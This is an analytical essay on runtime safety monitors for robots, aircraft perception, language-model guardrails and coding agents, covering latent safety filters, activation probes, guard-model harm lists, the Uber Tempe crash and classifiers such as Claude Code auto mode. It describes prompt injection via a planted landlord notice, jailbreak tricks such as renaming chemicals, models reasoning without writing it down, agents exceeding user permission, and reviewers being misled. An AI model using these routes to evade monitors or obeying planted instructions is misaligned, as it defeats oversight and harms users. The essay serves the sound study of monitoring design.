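A probe estimates whether a failure is coming, while a latent safety filter also calculates whether the robot can still avoid it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced the method for failures that are hard to define by distance, such as spilling a drink. The filter relies on a world model, a network trained to predict the effects of the robot's actions.

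An encoder first turns the camera images into a latent state z, which is the world model's internal description of the scene. For any action a, the world model predicts the next state, z′. A classifier, trained on labelled examples of failures, gives each state a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. The filter then calculates a value for each state:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

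V is the smallest margin the robot would have from now on if it always chose the safest action. Suppose it is carrying a full cup and its current margin is 0.3. The safest action, slowing down, leads to a state where V is 0.1, and the fast turn that the policy proposes leads to one where V is −0.2. V is therefore 0.1 now, so the robot can still avoid a spill, but it could not after the fast turn. The filter rejects the turn and slows the robot down. It can do this well before anything in the camera image looks wrong.

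Calculating V exactly is impractical because z is so large (544 numbers in one experiment). The researchers instead approximate V by reinforcement learning, using futures that the world model generates, so if the world model is wrong about the future, the filter is wrong too. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that the original filters can miss new kinds of failure, and even known ones, because their safety estimates are too optimistic in unfamiliar situations. *When World Models Lie* (2026) is about the same problem.

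The encoder can also cause misses. If it gives a full cup and an empty cup the same latent state, the filter must either permit fast turns with both or forbid them with both. *AnySafe* (2025) lets users change the definition of a failure while the robot is running, but it defines failures by similarity between latent states, so a new definition still can't distinguish the two cups.

How much such a filter shares with the system depends on the policy. If the policy has its own perception, the world model acts as a second perception network and may catch some of the policy's mistakes. If the policy was trained in the same world model or uses it to plan, a false prediction can lead the policy to choose a dangerous action and the filter to allow it.

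### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared a monitor that reads activations with two that don't. Their system is a small neural network that finds the runway in a picture taken from an approaching aircraft. They distinguish three kinds of threat, and pair each with a monitor:

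- The aircraft may be outside the conditions for which engineers designed the system. A monitor checks its position and attitude, as GPS and motion sensors would report them, against the limits for a normal approach.
- The picture may differ from the training pictures even though the conditions are permitted. A second monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, edges and the amount of detail, and rejects pictures with extreme values. It does not use the network at all.
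- The network may be wrong about a perfectly ordinary picture. A third monitor compares its activations, just before the output, with those it produced for correct detections in training.

The researchers tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20% of them, by a strict standard that counts an imprecisely placed runway as an error. They then added blur, fog, glare and noise to the pictures. The table gives shares calculated from their results. False alarms are the share of correctly handled pictures that a monitor rejected.

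| What the monitor reads | Coverage, ordinary pictures | False alarms, ordinary pictures | Coverage, heavy noise | False alarms, heavy noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | not tested | not tested |
| Properties of the picture | 20% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| The network's activations | 20% | 8% | 6% | 46% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | not tested | not tested |

On ordinary pictures, only the activation monitor did much better than chance. The first two monitors performed about as well as one that rejects 20% of pictures at random, which would catch 20% of the errors and raise false alarms on 20% of the other pictures. The activation monitor caught about as many errors as the first two, with less than half the false alarms.

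Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement each other, since together they caught 48% of the errors. That is close to the 51% expected if their misses were independent, but monitors that reject pictures almost at random produce the same pattern, because random rejections are independent of one another. Together, the three monitors also rejected 39% of the pictures that the network had handled correctly.

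Heavy noise reversed the activation monitor's advantage. The network was wrong on 82% of the noisy pictures, and the monitor caught 6% of these errors while rejecting 46% of the correct results, so ignoring it would have been better. This is probably because the monitor checks the activations belonging to each runway that the network reports. When noise hides the runway completely, there may be nothing to check, as when a rule checker receives an empty object list. If the network finds the runway despite the noise, its activations are unusual and the monitor rejects a correct answer. The monitor did better on the other heavy corruptions, but its coverage never exceeded 34%.

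The picture monitor caught every error under heavy noise, but only because it rejected every picture. It also did poorly with one kind of moderate blur, catching 16% of the errors and rejecting 22% of the correct results. Dario and colleagues recommend checking the picture first, then using the activations for finer decisions about the pictures that remain. They also say that the monitors' false alarms are still too frequent for safety-critical systems.

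### Probes beside separate classifiers

In language models, activations have worked better as a monitor's input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Anthropic developed to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The guardrail has to withstand jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A linear probe reads Claude's activations while Claude writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier, trained from a smaller Claude model, also reads the conversation. The guardrail then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights.

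The probe takes little computation. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe that reads every layer would need about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe was nearly as accurate as the small classifier in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to find jailbreaks. Both raised false alarms on one ordinary conversation in a thousand. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and it stopped more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, as one would expect if some layers have lost information that others retain.

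Combining the probe with the classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining two classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores on the same exchanges they used for the test, which can make results look better than they are, but equal weights worked nearly as well. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

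The probe was the most useful addition, despite having the closest ties to the system, because it uses different evidence from the two classifiers, which are both language models that read the same text. In a jailbreak, Claude has usually understood the request but fails by complying. Some attackers, for instance, got the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. To give a useful answer, the model has to keep track of what the words stand for, so its activations probably contain the real meaning even if the text looks harmless. In the noisy landing pictures, by contrast, the network had failed to extract the runway.

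A probe can therefore work well as a monitor when the system has the relevant information but acts badly on it, and poorly when the system never extracted that information. This also fits the robot cases. A policy that is fumbling a grasp may have activations typical of fumbling, whereas one that has mistaken glass for open space would not be expected to have unusual activations.

Attacks by people who could adapt to the finished guardrail give weaker evidence. These attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier version with two classifiers and no probe. The earlier rate would predict between one and two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. The two versions also protected different Claude models. The newer version clearly needed less computation, about an eighth as much as the earlier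 one.

This design saves computation by letting the probe decide most cases by itself. On a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. An attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier, however different the classifier's errors are from the probe's. Running both on every exchange would avoid this but lose most of the saving.

### Reasoning that never reaches the text

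Monitors that read a language model's written reasoning may be losing some of their value. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can plan something harmful without writing any of it down, a monitor that reads text can't detect the plan before the model acts.

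A probe could help only if developers knew in advance what to look for and had labelled examples of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a model's activations into a written explanation without needing labelled examples. A reader could find an intention in the explanation that nobody had thought to train a probe for. But the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, and someone or something still has to judge whether it describes a danger.

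In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. These monitors are harder to evaluate for hidden intentions than for jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues could test their probe on thousands of attacks whose harmfulness other models could grade from the text. No comparable collection of hidden intentions exists, so nobody can say with much confidence what share of them a monitor would catch. An additional monitor can be worth having without that figure, as long as its false alarms are tolerable and nobody treats the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety.

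### What retraining does to a probe

Retraining the system can change a monitor's coverage by changing which failures reach it, as happened in the driving simulator of Terrosi and colleagues. A monitor that reads activations can also fail because its weights fit only one version of the network. In the earlier example, activations of 1.5 and 0.3 gave a score of 0.85. Suppose that retraining leaves the system's behaviour unchanged but swaps the roles of the two activations. The same dangerous case now produces 0.3 and 1.5, and the score drops to 0.13. The system's output would not show that the alarm had stopped working. A laser scanner or a classifier that reads only text does not have this problem.

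Real retraining may move the activations far less than that, so an old probe might keep most of its coverage. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4's activations for their experiments but Claude Sonnet 4.5's own activations for the guardrail that protects that model. Refitting a probe for a language model takes fairly little work, because developers can run the same recorded conversations through the new version and record its activations.

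Refitting takes more work for a robot. The retrained policy moves differently, so an old recording of a failed attempt doesn't show whether the new policy would fail there, or what its activations would be during the attempt. The real-robot tests in *SAFE* used 390 failed attempts by a single version of one policy. A developer who retrains every few weeks would have to keep collecting new failures, which would take longer as the policy improved and failed less often.

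## Monitors that share the system's concepts and specification

A monitor can have its own sensors and its own perception network, read none of the system's activations, and still sort what it detects into the same categories as the system. Suppose a second company builds a stop function for the warehouse robot, with its own lidar and its own network. Both companies work from the warehouse's specification, which lists people, shelves and vehicles as the things a robot may meet. If the specification is flawed, both products can fail in the same aisle even though they share no parts.

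Three different defects can cause this:

- A category is missing. A stepladder is not a person, a shelf or a vehicle, so neither company collects pictures of stepladders, and both networks treat one as background.
- A category has the wrong boundary. Both companies trained on pictures of people standing up, so both networks classify a kneeling technician as part of a shelf.
- A rule is wrong. Both networks recognise the technician, but the specification says that people in vehicle lanes will step aside, so neither product stops.

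More pictures of kneeling people would correct the boundary but wouldn't help with stepladders, and no number of pictures would correct the rule. Tests based on the same specification could easily miss all three defects, because they would contain no stepladders and perhaps no kneeling people, and would count driving towards the technician as correct.

If these defects cause a share s of the system's dangerous failures and also make the monitor miss them, the monitor's coverage can't exceed 1 − s. With s = 0.2, coverage is at most 80%, even with perfect sensors and flawless code. Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes while working from a specification that others had already debugged, but when the specification itself is wrong, even faultless programming reproduces the error.

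A vague specification can have a similar effect. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who work on machine learning for critical products, mostly in the car and telecoms industries. Six described missing requirements for how varied or complete the training data should be. One had to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Five found it hard to define what a monitor should measure. Two teams that fill such gaps separately may well fill them in the same way, for example with whatever data is easiest to collect.

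### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

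The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. Uber's software then had to predict where she was going. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and combined the object's past positions with a typical goal for its class. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its past positions and treated it as new.

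| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
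| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

About 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer could. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second in case the hazard was a false alarm, and to rely on the operator in the meantime, but the car did not alert the operator when that second began. If the braking that Uber permitted could no longer prevent a collision, the car would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and hit her at 39 mph.

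All three defects contributed. A person pushing a bicycle did not fit neatly into one class, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The list of goals had no entry for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. A stable pedestrian label might still have helped, because the software could then have predicted a crossing from her measured speed. Instead, the label kept changing, and the rule about past positions erased her movement each time. Judging by the width of the lanes, she walked roughly 30 feet straight across the road between the first detection and the impact, so her positions alone showed where she was heading.

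The one-second wait probably mattered less than these earlier errors. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and by a rough calculation from NTSB's figures, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph without the wait. A second system with separate sensors but the same classes and rules might have changed its labels at other moments, but each change would still have erased its record of her movement.

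The operator was also a monitor, and she did not depend on Uber's categories to see that something was crossing the road. But she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of several contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

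### The emergency braking that Uber had disabled

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, City Safety, which could detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one of two conflicting commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated City Safety's response to 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The braking would have started 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 variations, the car avoided the collision by slowing enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the braking reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph.

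Those results are probably too favourable. Volvo assumed ideal sensors that would recognise the danger as soon as the woman was within 50 metres, which leaves out the classification problem that Uber's software failed to solve. The NTSB also gives limits for City Safety that fit poorly with the simulation. The pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce speed by at most 28 mph. The car was travelling at almost 44 mph, so a 28 mph reduction would have left it at about 16 mph, rather than the simulated speed of less than 10 mph. The report does not explain the difference.

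A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, is better evidence. Thatcham drove a standard XC90 at the crash speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. City Safety would therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but 17 out of 20 is not an estimate of its coverage.

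Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and left City Safety on. It also changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second wait. In Uber's own simulation, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

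### Lists of harms

In a guardrail, the categories are usually a written list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard 4 checks the inputs and outputs of language models, and Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists 14 categories, including violent crimes, hate, elections and specialised advice, such as harmful medical or financial guidance. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 also uses the same image encoder as two of the Llama 4 models it was designed to guard, so an encoder error could cause both the monitor and the model it checks to misread an image.

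The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories for Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen models, and none of them is specialised advice. If the developers of a chatbot and of its guard both worked from a list that omits bad advice as a category, nobody trained the chatbot to avoid recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, or the guard to catch it.

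A guard model may still catch a harm missing from its list by generalising from similar cases. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores of 70% to 86% for Roblox Guard 1.0 on four test sets with kinds of harm it had not explicitly seen in training. These sets probably also contain familiar harms, so the scores don't measure performance on new harms alone.

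*ProGuard* (2025) tests this more directly. It removed half the categories from a list of harms and asked models whether unsafe content fitted any that remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini tended to pick one of the remaining categories even when none fitted. Choosing the wrong category matters little if the guard still flags the content. But all the content in this test was unsafe, so it can't show how often a guard would have passed an unlisted harm as safe.

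*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses a much longer list, with 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, and builds about 1.26 million prompts around them. For each harmful subcategory, it also generates harmless requests with the same topic and similar words, which should make the boundaries more accurate. However, the method still produces no examples for harms missing from the policies.

Other guards let the operator change the list. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes models that label content under whatever policy the operator supplies. *SingGuard* (2026) starts from 27 categories that the operator can narrow, extend or replace. An operator who learns about the dangerous dose could add a rule that day without retraining the guard, but someone has to think of the rule first. If the operator also gives the chatbot this policy as its instructions, a mistake in the policy affects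 both the chatbot and the guard.

Guards whose lists look similar also draw the line between harmful and harmless in different places. Qwen3Guard can label a case "controversial", and the operator decides whether that counts as harmful. For the largest version, counting these cases as harmless instead of harmful, with the guard's judgements unchanged, raised its F1 score on one public test from 69 to 81 and lowered it on another from 91 to 76. F1 combines the share of harmful cases that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are justified, and has a maximum of 100.

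Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* warns that a guard can be expected to do better on tests that share its policy, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes its own categories as one deployment policy rather than a general definition of harm. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) criticises training and testing guards under one fixed definition, and proposes testing them under definitions not used in training.

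A low score may therefore reflect a disagreement about harm. The Qwen team tested guards on its own collection of 1,412 Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics. Qwen3Guard scored between 84 and 89 in its strict mode, while seven guards from other developers scored between 6 and 48. Llama Guard 4 scored 19 even though its list of harm categories includes elections, so a missing category can't fully explain the low score. Llama Guard 4's developers may have defined harm differently, and many people would not want a guard to block everything that the Qwen team counts as harmful.

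Even when a harm is on a guard's list, the guard may recognise it poorly. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that the standard deviation of a guard's F1 score across categories was generally above 10 percentage points. WildGuard, which resisted attacks best in those tests, let through almost no attacks in strictly prohibited categories but noticeably more in less regulated ones, such as market manipulation.

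### Labels that come from other models

A guard model learns what to flag from labelled examples, and developers increasingly get both the examples and the labels from other models. The Qwen team built Qwen3Guard by training its Qwen3 models on more than a million examples, some of them labelled by people. Because models with safety training rarely write unsafe answers, the team generated unsafe ones with an earlier Qwen model that had no such training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and another helped to correct them.

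The votes matched a set of human labels with an F1 score above 0.9, but they could score this high and still miss a rare kind of harm. If the Qwen models all treat some dangerous advice as harmless, they will label it safe and the guard will learn to let it through. A Qwen chatbot with the same blind spot would be likely to give that advice, so the guard would fail where it is most needed.

Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, tested how well small guards reproduce a larger one. They used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts, trained six small classifiers on the labels, and tested all the models on prompts that Llama Guard 3 had not labelled. Llama Guard 3 stopped 74% of the harmful prompts. The two largest of the small classifiers stopped 71% and 77%, and a much smaller one stopped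 49%. Llama Guard 3 and the small classifiers correctly classified only about 14% of the prompts in one category, harmful advice, and usually labelled the rest safe.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had widened the standard category of bad specialised advice to include other harms that take the form of advice. They blame this definition for the failures, because models of very different sizes failed in the same way. But the small models all learned from one teacher, Llama Guard 3, so their agreement is weak evidence. The teacher also applied its own, narrower category, so the training labels probably contained few examples of the wider one. Under either explanation, a larger student would not solve the problem. The researchers themselves say that the teacher limits how well its students can perform, and that every student inherits its blind spots.

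### Checks that need fewer concepts

A check that uses fewer categories has fewer to get wrong. In Tempe, a check for occupied space would not have needed to classify the woman. She was partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before the impact, about 28 metres ahead. The car's braking distance from 44 mph was about 21 metres, based on the police estimate of how hard it could brake on that road. A check that applied full braking within a third of a second would have stopped the car in time. With a delay of half a second, the car would have hit her at about 16 mph instead of 39.

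A check for occupied space can't represent that somebody beside the lane is about to step into it. Adding speed and direction would help, and this requires linking successive measurements of the same object, but not classifying it. Uber's software broke that link each time it changed the object's label. Occupied space also doesn't indicate how dangerous a collision would be.

Enforcing a limit on speed or force doesn't require detecting a person. A 200-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of 225 joules, and at 0.3 metres per second it has 9. A controller can enforce the lower speed using only a wheel sensor. But the limit doesn't account for whether the robot is slowly pushing somebody off a loading dock or carrying boiling water. Choosing the limit also takes some idea of harm, since a push that a healthy adult barely notices could knock over a frail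 person.

For a software agent, the equivalent is a limit on where data may flow. A rule that customer records must stay on the company's network needs labels for the data and its destinations, but no list of harmful topics. The rule can't cover harm done through permitted routes, such as dangerous medical advice to the customer who asked for it, or a payment of the wrong amount to an approved supplier.

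### How much a monitor must share

A useful monitor still has to share at least one concept with the planner. A device that stops the robot at random shares none, but it is as likely to stop a harmless movement as a dangerous one. To do better, a monitor has to respond to the harm that the planner is supposed to avoid, such as hitting a person, so its designers and the planner's designers need at least that concept in common.

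Two components can share a concept without misapplying it in the same cases. Uber's software and City Safety both had categories for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's software failed to predict the woman's path because her label kept changing, while Thatcham's test suggests City Safety would have braked for her. Components with different categories can also make the same error. An object detector and a laser scanner that measures free space share almost no categories, yet both can treat a descending staircase as open floor.

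The errors that a system and its monitor share matter more than the vocabulary they share. Developers can't find these errors by testing both components against the specification that caused them. They need cases from outside the specification, such as accidents, complaints and the experience of people who do the work.

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they had encountered jaywalking pedestrians while testing. The company used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for jaywalkers. The training's designers had therefore anticipated a hazard that the software's list of goals left out.

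## Language-model guardrails that read the same context

A language-model agent and its guardrail can read the same text before they decide. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching a mailbox, running commands or changing a payment. It reads a lot of text as it works, some of which may come from people who want to misuse the agent.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a task from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The rent is going up by 100, so the agent should change a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. In the attacked version, the notice also contains a planted instruction to send a different standing order to a stranger's account. Planting instructions in content that a language model reads, to divert it from the user's task,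 is called prompt injection. The agent has to read the notice to adjust the rent, so it also reads the planted instruction.

### Who writes the context

By the time the agent changes the standing order, several authors have contributed to its context.

| Part of the context | Who writes it | How the agent should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The product's developer | Follow them |
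| Requests and replies | The user | Follow them within the developer's limits |
| Reasoning, messages and tool calls | The agent | Build on them |
| Tool results, such as files, web pages and emails | Anyone who can write to the source | Use them as information, never obey them |

The model receives all of this as one stream of text, with tags marking the source of each part. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these tags. They put identical text inside different tags and trained linear probes on the resulting activations, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When they applied the probes to text written in the style of one source but tagged as another, the probes' output usually followed the style rather than the tag. This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make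 an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest measured confusion to 70% at the highest.

A guard that is also a language model and reads the same notice can make the same mistake as the agent. If it treats the planted text as the user's request, it will classify the payment to the stranger as authorised. The same text then causes both the agent's error and the guard's failure to catch it. The guard may catch most of the agent's ordinary mistakes but almost none of these attacks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to an existing language-model monitor that audits agents, because hostile content can influence the auditor as well.

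Withholding the hostile text from the guard can keep that text from influencing it, but also removes information. If a dangerous action and a harmless one differ only in the withheld text, the guard receives the same input for both. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate on such pairs must then add up to at least 100%, by the same information limit that applies to shared cameras.

Such pairs are common because permission often depends on something outside the action. A refund may be allowed while an employee has authority to approve it and forbidden after the company withdraws that authority. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios of this kind, each with one operation in two lawful and two forbidden situations. Two of the eight guards tested, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, used the evidence of permission correctly in all 160 test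 cases. Qwen3Guard, which applies its fixed list of harms, approved all 80 lawful requests but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A designer therefore has to remove what an attacker could have written and keep what shows the user's permission, which is difficult when both are in the same email.

### A critic that doesn't read the page

In December 2025, Google announced the User Alignment Critic, a guard for the agent in its Chrome browser that makes this cut very strictly (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Chrome's main planning model reads web pages and proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to a basket. The critic, a separate model built with Gemini, decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, the planner gets feedback and tries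 again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

If a user asks for a T-shirt and the agent tries to email her address book to a stranger, the critic can reject the email because she didn't ask for it, without knowing which page prompted it. A fraudulent shop seems harder for the critic to recognise, since buying a T-shirt there also matches the request. Whether the critic could do so depends on what the metadata contains, which Parker does not specify. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner but argues that approving or rejecting an action is a simpler job.

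Chrome has other safeguards besides the critic. A gating function, which also receives no untrusted web content, decides which websites are relevant to the task, and the agent can't use the others. Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent signs in with a saved password, and the agent tries to pause before making purchases or sending messages. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) still described the critic as working from metadata alone. The critic is clearly separated from the web, but neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how many diverted actions it stops.

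### What Claude Code's classifier reads

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes, and they accepted 93% of these requests. Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, replaces most of the requests with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results.

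Hostile content enters through tool results, so leaving them out keeps planted instructions from reaching the classifier directly. The agent's prose is left out because it could contain a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action. The classifier can often judge an action without either. For example, if a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to do so, the classifier can recognise an unauthorised transfer from the command alone.

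Anthropic also tried other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results lowered performance on a set of real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user allowed. A version that read only tool calls had the fewest misses but blocked actions users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these alternatives.

The classifier performed worse with the full transcript in a test of overeager agents, not planted instructions, so withholding text apparently helped even without an attacker. Anthropic suspects that the classifier copes better with less text, and that the agent has fewer chances to sway the verdict by describing its actions favourably. The version with only tool calls had too little text, because it left out the user's words, which are the main evidence of permission.

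The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter checks each action and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on actions from its own employees' sessions and on synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
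|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 17% may also be too low, because the 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, which excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

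In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier had the relevant text in this case but misread it, so withholding more text would not have helped.

Unclear requests make this problem worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. More than a third of all actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check, and the agent often used such edits instead of commands. Among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it caught only about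 30% of the dangerous ones and stopped 32% of the harmless ones, so blocking actions at random would have worked about as well. Ji and colleagues stress that these tasks differ fundamentally from ordinary use, but the test does show that the classifier has little basis for judging an action when the user's messages don't settle what the agent may do.

### The August 2026 tests

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with several tests, including one that compared the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in a permission request. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode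 blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The published counts also show that the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of commands overall. People were therefore less likely to object where auto mode failed, possibly because those commands looked less alarming. A person who clicks through the commands the classifier has approved would add very little.

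The researchers inserted the commands and made them clearly dangerous, so the 89% doesn't measure how many of Claude's own mistakes auto mode catches. It also doesn't show that auto mode beats a careful engineer, because the testers were working in a test environment, not on their own code, and had less to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

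Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model rated the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and the sample contained only flagged sessions, so some of the difference may come from who used each mode and what they used it for.

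Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested with auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the agents resisted nearly every attack themselves and left the monitor almost nothing to catch. The result is good evidence that the agents and monitor together resist these attacks, but very weak evidence about which attacks the monitor would catch by itself.

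The programmer Simon Willison has long warned about such attacks and had predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents that year (Willison, 2026). He wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, a security researcher reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an attack outside the 72 scenarios succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in a few small trials.

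### Where a value came from

Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of withholding tool results. Suppose a user asks Claude to cancel her job on a shared computer cluster, and Claude issues a command to cancel job abc123, a name she never mentioned. Claude may have looked it up correctly, picked the closest match or invented it, and the classifier can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't receive the search results. It must therefore risk either blocking a legitimate request or letting Claude cancel a colleague's job.

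OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer, itself a Codex agent, that typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Because it sees the tool results, the reviewer can check whether a search really returned job abc123, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written.

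*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, this reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in the main categories. But it also reports that human and automated attackers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands without the user's permission.

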